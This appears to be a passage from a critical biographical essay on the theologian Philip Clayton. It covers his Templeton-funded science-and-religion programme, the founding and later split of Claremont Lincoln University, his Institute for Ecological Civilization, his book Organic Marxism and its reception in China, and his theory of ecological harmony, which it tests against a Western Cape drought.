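That name illustrates what the foundation's critics complain about. The science journalist John Horgan accepted a Templeton fellowship in Cambridge in 2005 and wrote about it the next year in *The Templeton Foundation: A Skeptic's Take*. He reported that most of the speakers were Christians, and that when he told a foundation official he did not want science and religion reconciled, she replied that someone with his opinions should not have accepted the fellowship. The physicist Sean Carroll wrote in *Slate* in 2013 that he would not take the foundation's money because he thought scientists who did so lent their reputations to the idea that science and religion are two routes to the same truth.

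Grantees usually reply that nobody tells them what to conclude. The psychologist John Cacioppo was among the grantees who told *Nature* in 2011 that they had felt no pressure to produce results friendly to religion. There is no reason to doubt them, but Carroll's objection does not depend on pressure, because a foundation can bias a field by choosing which questions to fund and whom to invite, even if it leaves every grantee free.

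Horgan was writing about a journalism fellowship and Carroll about the foundation in general, so neither was attacking Clayton's programmes, but their criticism partly fits SSQ. Asking scientists how their work is a spiritual experience assumes that it is one. The foundation describes the participants as "committed to spirituality", although the organisers' list includes atheists. The organisers say that SSQ demonstrated that scientists of Nobel calibre can be people of faith. That is true, but a programme that looked for such people was bound to find some, and it could not show how common they are or whether they are right. The organisers did publish the doubters too, however, and Wilson complained that religious conviction had too small a place.

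Clayton was advising the foundation while it paid for SSQ, so he was not neutral in this dispute. The foundation later gave CTNS a grant to assess SSQ and two other programmes, mainly through surveys and interviews with about 500 participants. Participants can say whether they valued the experience but are poorly placed to judge whether it changed anyone else's mind.

### A university for several religions

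In 2003 Clayton moved to CST as Ingraham Professor, with a joint appointment at Claremont Graduate University. He writes in *Biography* that he founded the school's PhD programme in comparative theologies and philosophies. Comparative theologians study other traditions partly to reconsider what is true in their own, so the subject suited Clayton, who had argued that theologians must not set aside the question of truth.

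The school was close to collapse soon afterwards. Pacific Standard's *A Twist of Faiths* reports that by 2006 it had run up deficits of $5.5 million on an annual budget of $7 million, and that its regional accreditor moved to strip it of accreditation the week a new president, Jerry Campbell, arrived. Campbell cut staff and spending and won the accreditation back, but he still needed more students or donors. David Lincoln, a trustee who was an engineer and investor, thought that religions paid too much attention to theology and too little to getting along with other people. He and his wife Joan offered $10 million for an interfaith university, and eventually raised the gift to $50 million.

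The United Methodist Church objected first. It was due to provide about 8 per cent of the school's budget in 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Claremont seminary reaches beyond Christianity*, and some Methodists did not want that money to train imams and rabbis. In January 2010 the church's University Senate, which oversees its seminaries, issued a public warning about a "substantial reorientation of the institution's mission" and froze the funds. Campbell then recast the plan as a consortium. The church would fund only CST, which would go on training Christians, while the Academy for Jewish Religion, California, would train rabbis and the Islamic Center of Southern California would train Muslim leaders. The Senate restored the funds in June, according to UM News' *Senate OKs funds for Claremont, United*.

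Claremont Lincoln University (CLU) opened in autumn 2011 with Clayton as founding provost. He was also dean of CST and held posts at both institutions until 2013. In *Multifaith Theological Education*, a PBS television report, he said that training clergy of different faiths separately leaves them with an "us versus them" mentality, and he proposed training them in the same classroom.

Under the compromise with the church, future rabbis, imams and ministers studied mainly at their own academies and came together only for some interfaith classes. In spring 2012 Claremont Lincoln University had 30 graduate students, compared with 224 at Claremont School of Theology and 61 at the Jewish academy, which was an hour's drive away. Few of the Jewish students were willing to make the drive. The arrangement satisfied the Methodists but made Clayton's idea harder to test.

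Outside critics raised different worries. Mark Tooley, a conservative Methodist who led the Institute on Religion and Democracy, argued that a seminary without Christ at its centre should leave the church. Dennis Dirks, dean of the evangelical Talbot School of Theology, feared for the curriculum and alumni support. The historian Martin Marty doubted that the money would last, because "Jews pay for Jews and Baptists pay for Baptists". At the Methodists' general conference in 2012, a committee rejected a petition from a few members to remove CST from the list of official seminaries.

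Clayton answered the religious objection in an article for HuffPost. Opponents assumed that Christians who listen to other religions must say less about their own, but he thought the opposite was happening. He described an afternoon when a Jewish and a Muslim professor explained why their traditions favour dialogue and then asked the Christian students for their reasons, which none of them could give. Clayton concluded that working with other religions might make these students think harder about being Christian than an all-Christian seminary would.

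The story shows that the students had noticed a gap, but not how they filled it. Hyoju Lee, a Korean Methodist minister studying for a doctorate at Claremont, told *Pacific Standard* that after some months she had come to see Jesus as one way to salvation and perhaps not the only one. She was grateful for the change and afraid of where it might lead. Clayton could say that her faith had deepened and Tooley that she proved him right, but they would be disagreeing about whether Christianity requires the belief she gave up. The university did not always encourage such arguments. A spokeswoman told The Christian Post, in *California Seminary to Be Part of First Inter-Religious University*, that Christian students in the shared classes were instructed not to proselytise, so that everyone could concentrate on solving problems together.

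### The split and what followed

CST announced in April 2014 that it was ending the partnership. By then CLU had cut its planned degrees, which had included interreligious studies and interfaith chaplaincy, to a single master's in ethical leadership. It was also seeking its own accreditation and moving courses online. The Claremont Courier's *Schools part ways as Claremont Lincoln seeks accreditation* gives both sides. CST's trustees said CLU had become secular. Campbell, by then running CLU, called that a misunderstanding and said he had always meant CLU to be independent. John Cobb, the process theologian and emeritus professor at CST, blamed a "corporate model" of education that the faculty would never have accepted had they known about it at the start.

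Campbell is probably right about independence, because CLU had been a separate corporation from the beginning. CST has the better case on the curriculum, since Campbell himself said that CLU taught none of the religions, only how to lead people across them. SSQ had brought together people who shared a profession and asked them to talk about their faiths. CLU at first gave its participants shared social problems to solve, but it ended up teaching the problem-solving and leaving the faiths to its partners. In *Next Steps for Claremont School of Theology*, CST professor Jack Jackson dated the change to the previous 18 months, so it probably began while Clayton was still in office.

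CLU has since moved further from its origins. WRE News' *Claremont Lincoln University Debuts Graduate Programs Focused on Land Policy* (2025) describes new degrees in city planning and land-use law, due to begin in January 2026.

CST kept its ties with the Jewish academy and with Bayan, the Islamic school that had grown out of the project. It later moved from Claremont to Willamette University in Oregon, then returned to southern California and now operates in Westwood, Los Angeles. The Center for Process Studies, which promotes Whitehead's philosophy and had belonged to CST for 50 years, became an independent charity. CST has temporary leadership until June 2027 at the latest, according to Claremont School of Theology's *CST Announces Transitional Leadership Structure to Support Strategic Vision and Sustainable Future*. It also agreed to a new academic partnership with Bayan, starting in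 summer 2026, in which each school keeps control of its own affairs.

On 23 September 2026 CST and the Center for Process Studies launched Claremont International University, a graduate programme whose first students are expected in spring 2027. *CST Launches Claremont International University (CIU) in Collaboration with CPS* (Morningstar, 2026) describes it as based on process thought, with particular emphasis on how education can help bring about an ecological civilization. Clayton had retired by then, but he had been promoting that goal through his own institute for more than a decade.

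## Ecological civilization, China and the institute he founded

Clayton uses "ecological civilization" to mean a society that has reorganised its economy, politics and culture to fit the planet's limits. In *What Is Ecological Civilization?*, Clayton and Schwartz (2019) treat inequality, species loss and global warming as parts of one problem, which they trace to social and economic systems built on unlimited growth. Andrew Schwartz worked with Clayton at the Center for Process Studies and co-founded the Institute for Ecological Civilization (EcoCiv) with him. EcoCiv's *Approach* defines a civilization as the way people organise their lives together, from institutions to beliefs. It defines living ecologically as recognising that every living thing belongs to an ecosystem and preserving the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", a phrase from the conservationist Aldo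 Leopold.

On his website, Clayton quotes a line from the 2019 book: "in one sense we are not separately existing creatures at all." The line applies Whitehead's philosophy to human beings. Clayton needs the words "in one sense" because his theory of emergence gives individual agents causal powers of their own.

Sustainable development usually means meeting present needs without preventing later generations from meeting theirs, and it does not require a new economic system. Arran Gare's *Ecological Civilization as Multipolarity* (2026) describes supporters who hope to achieve it by freeing markets so that entrepreneurs will invent cleaner technology. Someone who wants only sustainable development might be satisfied, for example, once electric cars had replaced petrol ones, even if sales kept growing. Clayton welcomes the switch and expects market forces to complete it, as he told the writer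 Brian McLaren in the 2024 podcast *Seeing Nature as a Visionary*. But he also wants people to drive less, eat differently and take lower-carbon holidays.

The Chinese government also has a policy called ecological civilization. Pan Yue, then a vice minister at the state environmental agency, published an article on "socialist ecological civilization" in 2006. According to Green Social Thought, he wanted an ecological culture, drawing on China's traditional religions, because environmental laws were hard to enforce without one. The economist Pan Jiahua reports in *Ecological Civilization* that the term now appears in almost every study of environment and development that the government requests. He adds that, on the simplest reading, it is the Chinese equivalent of sustainable development. Clayton wants more than sustainable development, and Pan Yue's interest in culture is closer to his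 own.

Some people call "ecological civilization" an oxymoron. John Cobb, Clayton's mentor at Claremont, took them seriously in an essay that appeared in Chinese in 2007 and in English in the Center for Process Studies' *Journal of Ecological Civilization Studies* (2026). Cobb argues that "civilization" means the culture of cities, and that city dwellers have exhausted soils and exploited workers since Mesopotamia. He concedes that those who call the two words contradictory "have most of history on their side", though he is not quite ready to agree with them.

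### The lecture and the conference

Clayton has explained his turn to climate work in two ways. In the account he gave McLaren, he organised a lecture series at CST in 2008 on faith and the future of the planet, and Cobb remarked in passing during a lecture that climate change would cause millions of deaths. Clayton interrupted from the front row to ask whether he meant it. "Hundreds of millions, if not billions," Cobb answered. Clayton walked around the campus in the dark for a long time, and says that "EcoCiv was born that night". He felt that he "couldn't write abstract books any longer". Clayton cites no projection to support Cobb's figure.

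Clayton gives a more gradual account in *Seizing an Alternative*, a 2017 essay for *The Interfaith Observer*. He recalls that after almost thirty years the debate about science and religion had come to seem "more and more abstract". Working with scientists from many religions had made the religious side concrete for him, but from the scientific side he still learned what is the case and little about what ought to be. "Facts without values don't produce action at all," he writes. He therefore recommends starting from the values of one's own tradition, then learning the facts, then acting. In 1989 he had been more concerned that outsiders be able to criticise believers' claims. He does not explain in the essay what to do when believers' values conflict.

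The two accounts are compatible, but the change was less abrupt than it sounds in the podcast. Clayton published *The Predicament of Belief* three years after the lecture, his CV lists a paper on God and infinity as late as 2018, and he kept his chair until at least 2023.

In 2010 Cobb, by then in his eighties, began planning what he expected to be his last conference. He asked his four children whether he could spend their inheritance on it, and with friends he raised almost a million dollars. "Seizing an Alternative: Toward an Ecological Civilization" took place at Pomona College in Claremont in June 2015, with 82 working groups on subjects from agriculture to cooking. In *Clayton on Mind vs. Matter*, Clayton (2015) told a plenary session that humanity would have to "overturn the mechanistic view of nature". He was applying his long-standing argument against reductionism to politics. It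 isn't obvious that environmental politics depends on this argument, since someone with a mechanistic view of nature can still vote for a carbon tax.

Clayton's website gives the attendance as 2,000 and his curriculum vitae as 1,500. EcoCiv's *Our History* may explain the difference, since it reports that 2,000 people came to the plenary sessions and 1,500 took part in working groups. However, Ecozoic Studies' *Toward Ecological Civilization*, written within a year of the event, counts just over 800 scholars in the working groups and another 1,200 people at the plenaries and special events. The total of 2,000 looks sound, but the number who took part in the working groups is less certain.

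A month later the organisers chose Clayton and Schwartz to lead a new organisation, EcoCiv, and a $150,000 donation paid for its launch. EcoCiv held its first public event that October. It divided society into twelve sectors, such as agriculture, law and the arts, and began consulting experts on each. Its main technique is "backcasting", in which participants describe the future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there. The obvious danger is that participants fail to connect that future to present conditions. Cobb had warned in *Section V Ecological Civilization* that without a connection to existing movements such visions become "utopian in the fully negative sense".

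### Activities and results

EcoCiv led the plenary session on justice at the 2018 Parliament of the World's Religions in Toronto. It has also worked repeatedly with Koreans. It announced a Korea–US dialogue in Claremont for November 2017, and the Center for Earth Ethics' *Ecological Thinking for Civilizational Change* advertised a later conference, held in Seoul and online, that EcoCiv organised with the Korea Green Foundation. The Parliament of the World's Religions' *Parliament Joins Dialogue on Ecological Civilization* describes a three-day interfaith forum at which Clayton, Schwartz and Cobb spoke. By Clayton's account, the grandest of these meetings was a summit in Seoul for South Korea, China and Japan, which EcoCiv held with the office of the South Korean prime minister.

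The water project is better documented. In July 2018 Clayton approached the South African theologian Ernst Conradie about a conference for cities running short of water, according to *Towards the Blue-Green City* by Ncube, Büchner-Marais and colleagues. Cape Town was a natural choice because it had recently avoided "Day Zero", the date when officials expected the taps to run dry. Six teams, covering three kinds of science as well as economics, politics and civil society, wrote position papers and met at the University of the Western Cape on 27 and 28 January 2020. EcoCiv's *W12 Congress* gives a figure of 130 experts from 15 countries. The University of Waterloo's *Water Institute member participating in inaugural W12 Congress* gives over 200 registrations from more than 25 countries, so some registrants may not have come. EcoCiv's *Highlights from the W12 Framework Conference in Cape Town*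 describes workshops on what cities might do over 5, 10, 20 and 30 years. The organisers turned the results into a framework for city officials. They had planned a public congress for that May, with Arnold Schwarzenegger as a speaker, but postponed it because of COVID-19.

EcoCiv's *Water* lists the conference's results as an online database of case studies, launched with UNESCO, and local networks in South Sudan, South Africa and Egypt. It gives no figures for water saved or people supplied. Cape Town avoided Day Zero before the conference, so that cannot count as a result, and EcoCiv's *Cities Facing Escalating Water Shortages* credits it to restrictions and extra supply. The framework and a volume of essays are real products, typical of a good academic conference. Evidence of practical success might be a city that repaired its pipes or changed its tariffs because an official had used the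 framework. Such influence is hard to trace, so the lack of evidence does not show that the project failed.

Clayton says that the institute is now called the EcoCivilization Coalition, but according to EcoCiv's own history, its core work returned to the Center for Process Studies in summer 2025, a few months after Cobb's death, under the name EcoCiv Institute. Both are probably right, and the programmes moved to the Center while the original organisation took up a new task. Resilience's *Jeremy Lent* names the writer Jeremy Lent as a co-founder of the coalition, and in May 2026 Earth Charter's *Exploring Jeremy Lent new book "Ecocivilization"* still referred to "early efforts" to build it.

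### *Organic Marxism*

Just before the conference, Clayton and Justin Heinzekehr, then a doctoral student at CST, wrote *Organic Marxism* (2014), Clayton's most political book. The book blames global capitalism for the worst ecological and humanitarian catastrophe in history. Its economic proposals draw a good deal on Cobb and the economist Herman Daly.

Austin Roberts (2017) explains in *Marx & Whitehead*, a favourable review, that the two authors keep Marx's social theory, history of economics and study of class struggle. They drop the claim that history follows a fixed course, and they do not want to abolish markets or private property. They also reject the classical Marxist view that philosophy and religion are by-products of the economy with no power to change it. Clayton had already raised the same objection to theories of mind in which thoughts exist but have no effects.

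Clayton and Heinzekehr replace these doctrines with ideas from Whitehead. If events are open-ended and interrelated, no law of history guarantees a revolution, and human societies belong to a larger community of living things. If a paper mill polluted a river, a traditional Marxist would ask who owns the mill and who does the work. Clayton and Heinzekehr would ask that too, but they would also count the fish and the town downstream among those with a stake in the mill. They call for "hybrid" systems, which would let the owner go on making a profit under rules against pollution and the concentration of wealth.

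Roberts calls the book the first serious attempt to bring process philosophy into Marxism, overlooking Gare's 1993 book on Marxism, process philosophy and the environment.

A Marxist will object that owners who keep their profits can spend them on weakening the rules. Clayton and Heinzekehr respond by proposing to limit how much wealth a few people can acquire, but a government would have to pass that limit over the same owners' opposition. They ask whether European social democracy is enough and present their own position as a third way, though the hybrid system seems close to social democracy.

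Michel Weber also wants to join Marx to Whitehead, and in *The Marxian Tonality of Organopolitics* (2019) he cites Clayton and Heinzekehr's book with approval but raises a different difficulty. They distinguish pure from impure capitalism. Weber denies that the pure kind has ever existed, because governments have always propped up markets, above all through military spending. If he is right, we already have something like a mixture of profit and state control, and Clayton and Heinzekehr must explain why their mixture would turn out better. They can reply that present governments intervene mostly on behalf of business, so what matters is whom the rules serve. Weber also thinks that unemployment, computers and the isolation of individuals have undermined the old idea of class, which therefore needs new foundations.

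Other writers question the pairing of Marx with Whitehead. In the Center for Process Studies' *Whitehead the Pragmatist and Marxism as Pragmatism*, Corinne Hummel argues that Marx was already a process thinker and that he can add to Whitehead an analysis of the historical structures that constrain us. On this view, Whitehead needs Marx at least as much as the reverse. An essayist in Springs asks how Marx or Adam Smith could guide us through ecological changes that neither experienced. Clayton and Heinzekehr point to recent scholars who find environmental concerns in Marx's mature work, but those concerns make him a forerunner at most.

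### China and the liberal objection

The People's Press, a state publisher in Beijing, published a Chinese translation of *Organic Marxism* in 2015. This suggests that officials found the book acceptable, but it doesn't show that they adopted any of its policies. Clayton already had an audience in China. He lists annual lecture tours there from 2010, including 22 lectures on two tours in 2014, when he was also a visiting professor at Shanxi University. He was president of the Institute for the Postmodern Development of China (IPDC), a nonprofit with 35 centres in the country, which he visited once or twice a year. He has since stepped down. "Postmodern" here refers to the constructive postmodernism associated with Whitehead, which criticizes modern industrial society and offers an alternative to it.

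Liberals have reason to be uneasy about this work. Around 2016, during Clayton's presidency, the Institute for Postmodern Development of China published an article in Chinese arguing that a socialist country such as China has an advantage in environmental policy. The article's reasons are that the country's constitution commits the government to the public good and that the state has the power to restrain individuals and companies that do damage for profit. A defender of human rights will ask who restrains the state. If officials flood a valley to generate clean electricity, the villagers need courts, newspapers and the freedom to protest, because a constitutional promise to serve the public doesn't help them when the government alone decides what the public good requires. Pan Yue's experience also counts against the supposed advantage. He turned to culture because the state, despite its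 power, was struggling to enforce its own environmental laws.

Clayton and Heinzekehr could draw a reply from *Organic Marxism*, which has one chapter on freedom and human rights and another on democracy and justice. In it they set freedom for community alongside the liberal idea of freedom from constraint. They could say that a villager needs clean water as well as a vote, which is true, but a villager who can't criticise officials will find it harder to get the water. The reply works only if the newer rights supplement the liberal ones rather than replace them.

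### Five harmonies and a drought

In July 2026, in *The Building Blocks of Ecological Civilization*, Clayton restated his position in terms of harmony, an idea with deep roots in Chinese thought. He argues that the environmental crisis comes from human disregard for the harmony of nature, and that restoring harmony is the only way to a sustainable civilization. He calls the present an "event" of disharmony, following geologists who prefer that word for the Anthropocene, the period of human dominance over the planet. The geologists' international union had refused to recognise the Anthropocene as a formal epoch in March 2024. Clayton adds that calling it a new age would imply a problem with the earth, which is a strange inference because the proposed epoch was named after human beings.

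The Western Cape is a good test of the scheme. In 2025, a provincial minister described it as a water-scarce region that is growing hotter and drier and also has to cope with poverty and inequality (SAnews, *Water issues thrashed out at Hamburg Sustainability Conference*, 2025). The last column below applies each harmony to a drought there, a case Clayton does not discuss in the article.

| Harmony between | Clayton's reasoning | In a drought |
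|---|---|---|
| Human health and planetary health | People depend on flourishing natural systems | Keep the river alive and every household healthy |
| Culture and nature | Good policies fail if people go on consuming as before | Persuade people to give up lawns and full swimming pools |
| Part and whole | Individuals, cities and nations belong to larger communities | Let neither the city nor the farmers take everything |
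| Receiving and giving | Only an economy that gives back what it takes can last | Clean waste water and use it again |
| Humanity and the biosphere | People wrongly believe that they stand outside nature and may subdue it | Treat the river as more than a water supply |

This advice is sensible, and some of it constrains decisions. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 units of water until the next rains. Basic household needs take 30 and the river's minimum flow takes 20. The first and last harmonies protect both, which leaves 50. Fruit farmers need 45 to keep their trees alive and their seasonal workers employed, while the city's businesses need 25. Somebody has to lose 20 units, and the harmonies do not determine who, because farm and city are both parts of the whole. Clayton endorses a version of the Golden Rule that covers the planet as well as other people, but this does not settle the dispute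 either, since each side can sincerely say that it would give way in the other's place.

An equal percentage cut for everyone would also have problems. OECD's *Water security in Cape Town, South Africa* cites an estimate that South Africans use about 237 litres per person per day, against a world average of 173. The South African average includes both people who fill swimming pools and families who share a tap, and those families have little left to save. OECD's *Water Governance in Cape Town, South Africa* recommends reforming how the authorities allocate water so that they can manage such trade-offs. Clayton would need to add an allocation rule, for instance that the city may take the farmers' share only if it compensates them and their workers.

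His theory has the same gap. He says all five harmonies serve altruism, which includes putting the biosphere's interests above our own. If human and planetary health always went together, nobody would have to make that sacrifice. He also traces the crisis to the belief that humans are exempt from nature's principles, which he links to a common reading of Genesis 1:28. This is hard to accept, because people who considered themselves part of nature could still damage it when they were hungry or numerous enough. In the same issue, Cobb recalls that hunter-gatherers probably wiped out many of North America's large mammals, and that irrigation ruined soil in Mesopotamia as its population grew.

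Clayton ends with the "Great Turning", the activist Joanna Macy's name for the shift from an industrial growth society to one that sustains life. It combines action to slow the damage, new institutions and a change of consciousness. He writes that the steps "are not difficult to take", although he had told McLaren that nations trying to stand outside the global economic system "get crucified" by it. He could fairly answer the drought case by saying that people who already care about the river and their neighbours will bargain more generously over the missing 20 units. Cape Town's residents did use less water when campaigners asked them to, but the city also imposed restrictions.
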